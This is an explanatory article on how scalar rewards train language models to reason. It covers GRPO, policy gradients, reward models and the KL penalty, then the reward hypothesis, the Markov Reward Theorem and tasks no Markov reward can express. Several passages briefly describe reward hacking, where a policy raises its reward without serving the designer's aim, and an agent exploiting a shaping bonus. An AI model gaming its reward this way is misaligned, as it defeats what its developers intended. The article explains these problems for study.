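# What a single reward can and cannot teach a language model about reasoning

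## How a reward trains a language model to reason

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict text collected from the web. They then usually train it further, and reinforcement learning has become a standard part of that second phase. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a single number called a scalar reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

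Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early one in detail. Without adding worked examples of reasoning, the company rewarded a pretrained model for reaching the right answer in the required format on maths, coding and logic problems. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer chains of thought, recheck its work and try alternative approaches, although the reward did not depend on any of these. Researchers still dispute how much a single reward can teach a model about reasoning, and the dispute is often about details of the training step.

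### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose a language model is being trained on the problem of adding up the multiples of 3 between 1 and 100. There are 33 of them and their average is 51, so the answer is 1,683. The model in training is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible text a probability, given a prompt. The training software gives the policy the problem and samples, say, eight completions, each with its own chain of thought and final answer. Sampling is random, so the completions differ. In one, the policy counts 34 multiples and gets 1,734. In another, it sets up 33 × 51 correctly but multiplies incorrectly. In a third, it starts with 34, corrects the count to 33, and gets 1,683. A short program compares each final answer with the reference answer. If two of the eight completions give 1,683, the program returns 1 for those two and 0 for the other six.

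The update should now make the two successes more probable and the six failures less so. Its strength depends on the advantage, which measures how far a completion's grade lies above or below what the policy typically earns on that prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used, estimates "typically" from the group itself:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

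Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct completion gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The same formula gives quite different pushes when the policy finds the problem easier or harder:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
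| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large update, which helps on hard problems. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also reports the objection that very easy and very hard prompts produce small standard deviations, and dividing by them can make training unstable. One variant of GRPO drops the division, which leaves advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. With or without the division, the model learns nothing from a group in which all the grades are the same. The training set-up in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore collects only completions with a nonzero advantage, and updates the model once it has enough of them.

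Every token in a completion receives the same advantage. In the example, the attempt that first gives the count as 34 and then corrects it gets +1.73 on both the wrong count and the correction. The attempt with the faulty multiplication gets −0.58 even on its correct set-up. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes a way to add step-level supervision to GRPO because the algorithm has no explicit mechanism for credit assignment, that is, for working out which steps caused the success or failure. Repetition partly makes up for this. If 33 × 51 appears more often in successes than in failures, its advantages add up to a positive total over many groups. But that takes a lot of completions. DeepSeek sampled 16 for each of 32 problems at every training step and ran 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million graded completions.

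An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the text, so every token can have its own advantage. Murphy explains that training both networks takes about twice the time and memory of training the policy alone, which is a serious drawback for large models. GRPO avoids this by training only the policy, but it uses its samples less efficiently.

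### The objective and the update

In symbols, training tries to maximise the expected reward

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ]

where x is a prompt from the training set, y is a completion that the policy π writes for it, R is the grade, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The expectation E averages over prompts and over the completions that the policy might write. For a pass/fail grade on the final answer, J is just the probability of ending with a right answer, summed over every chain of thought that leads there. A sound derivation and a lucky one count alike.

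To climb towards a higher J, the algorithm needs its slope with respect to θ. That looks awkward, because the grade may come from a program that compares two strings, and such a program has no slope. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way round this. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and substituting this gives the policy gradient:

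∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The software can obtain everything on the right-hand side of the equation. It samples completions, looks up their grades, and computes how a change in each parameter would alter each completion's log-probability. A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and the completion's single grade applies to every term.

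Subtracting a baseline from R leaves the average slope unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the completion. Probabilities must sum to one, so pushing all completions up by the same amount cancels out. However, the baseline does change the noise. With raw grades of 0 and 1, failures would contribute nothing and successes would all push upward. Subtracting a baseline moves each completion according to how its grade compares with the rest. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, though this mean includes the completion being compared. A close relative of GRPO leaves each completion out of its own baseline. In a group of eight, this multiplies the advantages by 8/7 before any division by the standard deviation, and otherwise changes nothing.

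Practical systems often take several small steps on one batch of completions, and by the second step the policy already differs from the one that generated them. PPO and GRPO therefore track the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more probable by a set margin, often around 20%, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective until new completions are sampled. A matching limit applies to decreases for tokens with a negative advantage.

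The update can use only completions that the policy has sampled, which affects how to interpret DeepSeek's result. Murphy notes that many researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning created the rechecking and reflection in the model's chains of thought. The pretraining data already contained examples of such reasoning, and in one experiment that Murphy cites, a base model that had not been pretrained on such examples did not learn the behaviour from reinforcement learning. On this reading, the reward amplified habits that the model already had to some extent.

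### Outcome reward and process reward

The grade in the example is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. A process reward is given for intermediate steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) puts both into one notation by treating writing as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, where it equals R(x, y). A process reward is zero except at the end of each reasoning step, and the policy maximises the expected sum of the step rewards.

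Under process grading, the attempt with the multiplication error could earn credit for the right count and the right average and lose credit only on the last step. The step grades usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a trained model that scores each step of a chain of thought. An outcome reward model instead predicts whether the completion as a whole is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that step scores can mean two things. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is valid, while others estimate how likely it is to lead to the right answer, and a valid step need not raise that likelihood.

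### Where the grade comes from

The simplest grader is a fixed check, whose output researchers call a verifiable reward. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the final answer in a set place, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the reference. For code, it used a compiler and test cases. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its chain of thought between designated tags, and the two rewards had equal weight. Such checks are consistent and take little compute, but as Liu and colleagues observe, they need problems with known solutions, and most of them return a single pass or fail at the end of a long text.

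No rule can grade an essay or a piece of advice in this way. For such tasks developers train a reward model, usually from comparisons: a person sees two completions for the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard recipe relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each completion a score r and says that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two completions have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring completion a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Because these predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a score of 3 by itself doesn't show whether a completion is good.

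The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. It is trained on pairs of completions to minimise −log P, where P is the probability it gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.29 if the model scores the chosen completion 1.1 higher than the other, and 1.39 if the score is 1.1 lower. After training on many comparisons, the model can score completions that no person has read, and the policy can be trained on those scores. Lambert calls the result a proxy objective, since the model has learned from a finite set of human choices and will be wrong about some completions.

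A language model can also act as the judge. The developer gives it instructions on what to look for and either one completion or a pair, and it returns a score or a preference, often with a written critique. Surveys differ on how accurate such judges are. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models that write text before scoring generally beat those that output only a number, though they cost more to run. Lambert finds that language-model judges tend to do worse than established reward models on benchmarks built for reward models. The results seem to depend heavily on the choice of benchmark and judge.

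In practice, developers mix these graders. To build a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its own language models judge each pair of completions four times, shuffling the order because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. It trained the reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for either outcomes or steps, because it had observed that large-scale training led to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward in ways that do not serve the designer's aim. For the same reason, even on general tasks it used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. One company's experience with the reward models of its time does not settle whether better ones would have avoided this problem.

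### The penalty for drift

Training on a reward can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. It may lose skills that the reward does not measure, or wander into kinds of text on which a reward model's scores mean little. Developers can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the objective:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the completions that the policy writes. A completion that has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start contributes about 3 to that average, and β is the penalty per unit. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001, so the penalty for such a change is 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's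 drift but did not keep it close to the starting model.

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Murphy derives. The best policy gives each completion a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β)

With a pass/fail reward, this formula multiplies the weight of every correct completion by the same factor. If the starting model solves a problem 25% of the time and β is 0.5, the factor is about 7.4 and the success rate rises to 71%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. The correct completions keep their relative proportions, so if the starting model reached 1,683 by a sloppy route twice as often as by a careful one, the ideal trained model does too. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how much of the trained model's reasoning style can come from the starting model when the reward does not distinguish between correct answers.

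The penalty has become less common. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have turned it off entirely, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out. This is likely because a program that compares final answers has no training data, so it avoids a problem that reward models have. As the policy changes, a reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data, which Pan and colleagues describe as extrapolation.

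### Two jobs for one number, and three ways to fall short

A reward defines the task by determining which policies count as best, and it guides learning by supplying the direction of each update. Two rewards can have the same best policies but guide learning very differently. For example, a reward of 1 for a finished proof may have the same best policy as a reward that also gives credit for genuine progress towards one, but an algorithm that starts from a weak policy will get much further with the second. People arguing about whether a reward is adequate often confuse these two roles, and it helps to separate three kinds of shortfall.

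In the first case, no reward function ranks the behaviours correctly. Suppose people prefer explanation A to B, B to C, and C to A. A Bradley–Terry model would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which no three numbers can satisfy. Hiring more annotators or training a larger reward model would not help. Theorists disagree about whether goals worth having ever take this form. Murphy introduces the optimistic position as the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal, and adds that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

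In the second case, a correct reward exists but the grader cannot compute it. A developer who wants valid reasoning could easily define the ideal grade as 1 if every step is valid and the answer is right, and 0 otherwise. But a program that compares only final answers also gives full reward to a completion in which two errors cancel. This mismatch between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants is called reward misspecification, and it makes reward hacking possible. A better grader can fix it, at least in principle.

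In the third kind, the reward provides too little information to learn from, which can happen even with a flawless grader. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight completions has a less than 8% chance of containing a success, and the policy learns nothing from groups without one. A pass/fail grade also carries at most one bit of information, while a completion in DeepSeek's run could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536.

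*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is separate from accuracy. A reward model is accurate if it ranks pairs of completions in the right order. Its reward variance measures how far apart it scores the completions that the current policy is likely to write. If a policy mostly writes fluent text, a grader that ranks everything correctly but gives all fluent attempts nearly the same score has perfect accuracy and very low variance. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The proof of this comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each completion,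 but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In some experiments, training with a proxy reward model produced better results than training with the true reward. The variance also depends on the policy, so a grader that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

Adding rewards to supplement a sparse signal can change the task the agent learns. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball. This bonus comes more often than goals do and should speed up learning, but the agent may learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. One family of bonuses provably avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which rewards are discounted at each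 later step. The agent gains a bonus by moving to a better state, loses it by moving back, and gains nothing on balance by circling, so the best policy stays the same.

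## The view that one number can express any coherent goal

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged helps only if the original reward describes the task correctly. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that such a reward always exists. His reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected total of one numerical signal, the reward, is a good way to think about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas distinguished reward from pleasure and pain. For example, an athlete may train through pain because the reward lies in reaching a goal.

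*Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. It argues that perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities of an intelligent agent "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This is a claim about where abilities come from, so someone could accept the reward hypothesis, that every goal has a matching reward, and still doubt that maximising one would ever produce language. Sutton limited the bolder claim in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Asked why the paper did not cover how an agent builds internal models of the world, he answered that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

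*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts the thesis for some abilities, such as imitation, but objects to representing reward as a single number. Silver and his co-authors had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that other formulations are special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single number is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. For a developer who wants a language model to reason well, the older hypothesis matters more, because it concerns whether the right reward exists at all.

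### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) make the most complete attempt to turn Sutton's informal wording into an exact claim, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They represent a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the preference must also cover distributions over histories, such as a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. For a language model working on a maths problem, a history is the prompt and the solution so far, and each policy produces a distribution over such texts.

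Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where the preferences belong to a designer, who rewards a separate agent and may observe things that the agent does not. A developer who holds the reference answers is in that position.

One policy counts as better than another if its distribution over histories is at least as good at every length from some point onward. The reward hypothesis then becomes the mathematical claim that, for every such preference, there is a reward whose expected sum ranks all policies in the same order. Whether this claim is true depends on what the preferences are like.

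### Four axioms and the numbers they produce

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for rational preferences. Completeness requires a person to have a preference between any two options or be indifferent, so a customer offered tea or coffee must either prefer one or be equally happy with both. Transitivity rules out cycles, so if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she must prefer tea to water.

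Independence requires that if she prefers tea to coffee, she should still order tea when the café may have run out of hot drinks and would then give her water whatever she ordered. This holds however likely the water is, because her order makes no difference if the drinks have run out. Continuity requires that if she ranks coffee between tea and water, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives her tea with probability p and water otherwise.

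Break-even points turn preferences into numbers. If tea has a utility of 1, water has a utility of 0, and she breaks even at p = 0.7, then coffee has a utility of 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for a reward model's scores, and so is the unit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. But the unit matters in practical training, because doubling every reward without changing β halves the weight of the drift penalty relative to the reward.

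### A reward for each new step

These four axioms are already enough to make the reward hypothesis true, provided the reward may depend on the whole history. Let h be the history so far and h·t the same history with a new step t added. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for the step as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Adding up these rewards cancels the intermediate utilities. If the empty history has a utility of 0, the total is the utility of the finished text, so ranking policies by expected total reward is the same as ranking them by the original preference.

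Take the sum of the multiples of 3 again, and divide the solution into three steps: the count, the average and the total. Suppose the developer wants valid derivations. She dislikes a wrong answer, but she dislikes a right answer that does not follow from the steps before it even more. Her utilities might look like this:

| Count | Average | Total | Utility after each step | Reward for each step |
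|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 51 | 1,683 | 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | +0.2, +0.3, +0.5 |
| 34 | 51 | 1,734 | −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.2, +0.1, 0 |
| 34 | 51 | 1,683 | −0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | −0.2, +0.1, −0.2 |

The 0.5 in the top row means she finds two correct steps exactly as good as a 50% chance of the full correct solution and a 50% chance of a blank page. The sentence "the total is 1,683" gets +0.5 after a count of 33 but −0.2 after a count of 34, because the correct total is then 1,734. A reward based only on the latest step would have to give that sentence the same score both times.

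The formula allows either outcome or process rewards. If the developer cares only about finished solutions, she can set every intermediate utility to 0. The rewards in the top row then become 0, 0 and 1, and those in the bottom row become 0, 0 and −0.3. The totals and the ranking of policies stay the same.

Bowling and colleagues say that the hypothesis holds trivially in this form. They also warn that the reward requires complete memory of the history, and that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it. Memory is less of an obstacle for a language model than for a robot, because the text already contains the history.

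### The fifth axiom removes the memory

Most of reinforcement learning theory uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two different continuations, A and B. The axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step but can't depend on what comes afterwards. An opening step may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations or leave it alone, but never reverse it.

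The original statement of the axiom uses gambles, so it makes sense before anyone has assigned utilities. Suppose γ(t) is 1, t is a half-hour wait, A is a restaurant dinner and B is a sandwich. The first gamble gives a 50% chance of the wait followed by the dinner and a 50% chance of the sandwich at once. The second gives a 50% chance of the wait followed by the sandwich and a 50% chance of the dinner at once. Both gambles carry the same chance of a wait and the same chance of each meal, and the axiom requires the person to be indifferent to which meal comes after the wait.

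Reasonable people can easily break this axiom. Someone may want soup for dinner except on days when they had soup for lunch. The developer in the example breaks it too. After a count of 33 she prefers the continuation that ends in 1,683, and after a count of 34 she prefers the one that ends in 1,734. No values of γ between 0 and 1 allow both preferences, so a reward computed from each step in isolation cannot express her goal. Her goal can be expressed by a reward computed from the whole solution.

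The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The main step of the proof is to define r(t) as the utility of the history containing only t, and to let B in the fifth axiom be the empty history, whose utility is 0. The axiom then becomes u(t·A) − r(t) = γ(t) · u(A), which is the equation in the theorem. The preferences also determine how rewards are summed. If γ is 1 everywhere, the agent maximises a plain total or a long-run average. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 0 marks the end of an episode.

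The theorem holds in both directions. As Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, choosing a Markov reward therefore forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not the designer has thought about them. Some simple tasks provably violate at least one of these axioms.

### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem shows that a utility function exists but doesn't specify it. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for constructing a Markov reward. It sorts single steps and repeated steps by preference, then searches for break-even points between the best and the worst. For example, if taking a step twice is worth 1.9 times as much as taking it once, its γ is 0.9. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. However, the algorithm needs someone who can answer every question about gambles and whose answers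 already satisfy all five axioms. It also doesn't help construct a reward that depends on the whole history, which would require a utility for every possible text.

The theorem also does not provide a grader. A grader must detect that 34 × 51 is not 1,683 to give the bottom row of the table −0.3, and a program that compares final answers cannot do this.

The theorem also does not justify its axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled", which is accurate if it means that the exact conditions for it to hold are now known. Bowling and colleagues say they neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. Abel and Ho, one of whom also worked on the theorem, list the choice of axioms for goals as an open question.

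### Disputes over the axioms

Abel and colleagues object mainly to the completeness axiom. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared. More ordinary goods raise the same problem, since it isn't obvious what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and breakfast. The mathematician Robert Aumann had criticised the axiom in 1962 as too strong a requirement on the person who holds the preferences.

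Bowling and colleagues point out that completeness allows indifference, which is different from having no preference. That clarifies the axiom but doesn't answer the objection, because slightly improving one option can show which of the two someone has. A developer might be unable to rank a short, surprising proof against a longer one that generalises better. If she were indifferent, correcting a minor slip in the short proof should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent, and no pair of numbers represents her view.

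A better defence starts from Chang's own remark that one thing must be greater than another in some respect, such as mass or length. A developer who says that the proofs are for teaching has named one, and may then find the proofs easy to compare. Defenders can add, correctly, that training has to favour some completions over others anyway. But if the developer still has no view after stating her purpose, the reward will contain a ranking that she never held. Abel and colleagues recommend learning what each axiom rules out and staying open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not conclude that researchers should abandon rewards.

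Continuity fails if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that such a goal has no break-even point and needs two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first. A defender of the single-number view can reply that hardly anyone lives that way. People accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash when they drive to a café for coffee, which suggests that they give death a very large penalty but not an infinite one.

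The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In a common version, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the gamble on $5 million in the second. Yet in each choice, 89% of the probability leads to the same result whichever option they take. Without that shared part, both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Independence therefore requires a person to choose the same way both times, and no utility function fits the pair of choices that many people make.

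Bowling and colleagues respond to general evidence of human irrationality by separating goals from behaviour, since people may pursue a rational goal badly. This reply works for anyone who sees the inconsistency and wants to correct it. But some people understand the argument and still keep both answers, and calling them irrational assumes the disputed axiom.

Independence also excludes limits on averages. Suppose a developer wants the highest accuracy with an average length of no more than 1,000 tokens. She prefers policy A, with 70% accuracy at 1,000 tokens, to policy B, which reaches 90% but breaks the limit by averaging 1,500. Now suppose she mixes each of them half and half with policy C, which has 50% accuracy at 500 tokens. The mixture with A gets 60% at 750 tokens, and the mixture with B gets 70% at 1,000. Both meet the limit, so she now prefers the mixture with B, a reversal that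 independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues work through an example with the same structure and conclude that such objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. This keeps the theorem intact, but it excludes some objectives that are goals in the ordinary sense, such as the developer's.

The two sides disagree about risk partly because the word covers different things. Abel and colleagues say that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, whereas Silver and his co-authors say that a scalar can represent them. A person who values each extra dollar less than the one before will turn down many fair gambles while obeying all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A penalty on variance is different, because it depends on the whole spread of outcomes a policy might produce. Sometimes memory is enough to recover the right behaviour. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent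 that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then picks 0 or 1 itself. To keep its total steady, it must pick the opposite of what it received, and a reward that depends on the first number can teach it to do so. In general, though, a grader that scores one completion at a time can't measure how much the policy's completions vary.

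## The view that some goals fit no single reward

Before Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences a Markov reward can match, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, they imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises reward. Alice must turn her task into a number for each state and action, but she can't do this for some very simple tasks.

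### Three definitions of a task

Defining a task only by its best policy leaves out how the other policies compare. Suppose a robot on a grid should reach a goal square and avoid a square that is on fire. A robot that never leaves the start and one that walks into the fire both fail, but walking into the fire is worse. The instruction "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish these failures.

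Abel and colleagues therefore use three richer definitions of a task. In the simplest, the designer names a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all of them are optimal and every other policy earns less. A looser version lets the acceptable policies earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. In the second definition, the designer orders policies from better to worse and may leave some pairs unranked. In the third, she orders trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up single attempts. This can capture an instruction such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty".

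For each definition, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In one of them, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any direction will do. The robot's state is its position, so there are four acceptable policies: always north, always east, always south and always west. If a reward makes all four optimal, then every direction is an optimal move in every square, so a policy that zigzags is also optimal, even though the task forbids it.

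*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the optimal policies for a Markov reward are always those that choose from a set of permitted actions in each state, with any probabilities. Such a reward cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

### One task with two states

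An example with only two states makes the arithmetic easier to see. A robot alternates between a kitchen and a living room and plays either jazz or classical music in each. Its owner wants jazz in one room and classical in the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which. The music doesn't affect where the robot goes next.

A Markov reward gives one number to each pairing of room and music. Let k and l be the discounted numbers of visits to the kitchen and the living room, which are the same for every policy. The two policies that the owner wants have the values

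V(jazz, classical) = k · r(kitchen, jazz) + l · r(living room, classical)

V(classical, jazz) = k · r(kitchen, classical) + l · r(living room, jazz)

Their sum contains each of the four rewards once. So does the sum for the two policies she doesn't want, which gives

V(jazz, classical) + V(classical, jazz) = V(jazz, jazz) + V(classical, classical)

If both wanted policies have the highest possible value, V*, the values of the two unwanted policies must also add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, so each equals V*, and all four policies are optimal. A reward also can't merely give each wanted policy a higher value than each unwanted one, because the wanted pair would then have a larger total, and the two totals must be equal.

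In one attempt at a single reward, each room is visited once and rewards are not discounted. Jazz earns 3 in the kitchen and 2 in the living room, while classical earns 1 in the kitchen and 5 in the living room.

| Kitchen | Living room | Wanted | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Classical | Yes | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Classical | Jazz | Yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Jazz | Jazz | No | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Classical | Classical | No | 1 + 5 = 6 |

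The wanted pair and the unwanted pair both add up to 11. Other rewards could change that total, but the two sums would still be equal.

Abel and colleagues show that no reward can express the task, whatever the discount factor, even if the actions still affect which state comes next. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state will improve it. But changing one action of a wanted policy always produces an unwanted one. So if only one of the wanted policies were optimal, some unwanted policy would do better than the other wanted one. The owner's preferences violate the fifth axiom, because the music in one room reverses her preference in the next.

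### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a reward can express a given task in a given environment. It computes how often each relevant policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. A policy's value is found by multiplying each of these weighted counts by the corresponding reward and adding the results. A requirement such as "policy A must have a higher value than policy B" is therefore a linear inequality in which the rewards are the unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, either finds suitable rewards or proves that there are none.

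For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state, because any series of one-action improvements from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one must pass through one of these. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem if the rewards can be any numbers. If they can take only a fixed set of values, the problem can become NP-hard, which Abel and colleagues prove for a case in which every reward is 0 or 1.

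Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on environments with a handful of states and actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition. In nearly every condition, some sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although they warn that such trends may not hold in other environments. The experiment suggests that tasks no reward can express are not just contrived exceptions, though random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people set.

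A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Suppose an agent starts on one of two squares at random and should press button 1 on square 1 and button 2 on square 2. In the first environment, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other square, so the right policy always ends up on square 1. A reward of +1 for square 1 and −1 for square 2 makes this policy the best. In the second environment, the buttons' effects are swapped, so the same policy always ends up on square 2 and the rewards have to be reversed.

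No reward based only on the square works in both environments. But a reward for pressing the correct button would, so this example depends on a narrow kind of reward. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but do not prove it.

### Several objectives and the weighted sum

Designers often have more than one measure of success. For a delivery robot, one reward, R₁, might measure speed and another, R₂, care. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected totals a policy earns on these rewards. A multi-objective goal is a rule for ranking policies by these totals, and the simplest such rule is a weighted sum, w₁J₁ + w₂J₂. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that using fixed weights amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the combined reward w₁R₁ + w₂R₂.

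Skalse and Abate prove the converse, that if some Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Their proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts. The expected totals J₁ and J₂ for the original rewards and J for the single reward are all linear functions of that point. Two policies with the same J₁ and J₂ tie under the multi-objective goal, so they must also have the same J.

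Because the points that policies can reach fill a solid region, Skalse and Abate can extend this to the whole space around it, where no movement that leaves J₁ and J₂ unchanged can change J. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of J₁ and J₂. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about combining the preferences of a group's members.

Many natural goals are not weighted sums:

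- **Strict priority.** Suppose care comes first and speed only breaks ties. With a weight of 1,000 on care and 1 on speed, a policy that is 0.001 worse on care but 2 better on speed gains a point overall, so it wins when it should lose. A larger weight shrinks the loss of care that can cause this mistake but never removes it, because policies that choose at random can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.
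- **Worst case.** Suppose the lower of the two totals decides the ranking. Policy A earns 10 and 0, policy B earns 0 and 10, and a policy that picks one of them at random for each attempt averages 5 and 5. The mixture should win, but its weighted sum is the average of the other two, so it can't beat both.
- **Threshold.** Suppose a policy needs a care total of at least 5 and nothing else matters. Policies with totals of 6 and 8 should tie, and both should beat a policy with 4. Any weight that puts 6 above 4 also puts 8 above 6.

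Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can express these goals only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold. The same is true of goals that maximise one measure while limiting another, such as the earlier goal of high accuracy with a limit on average length.

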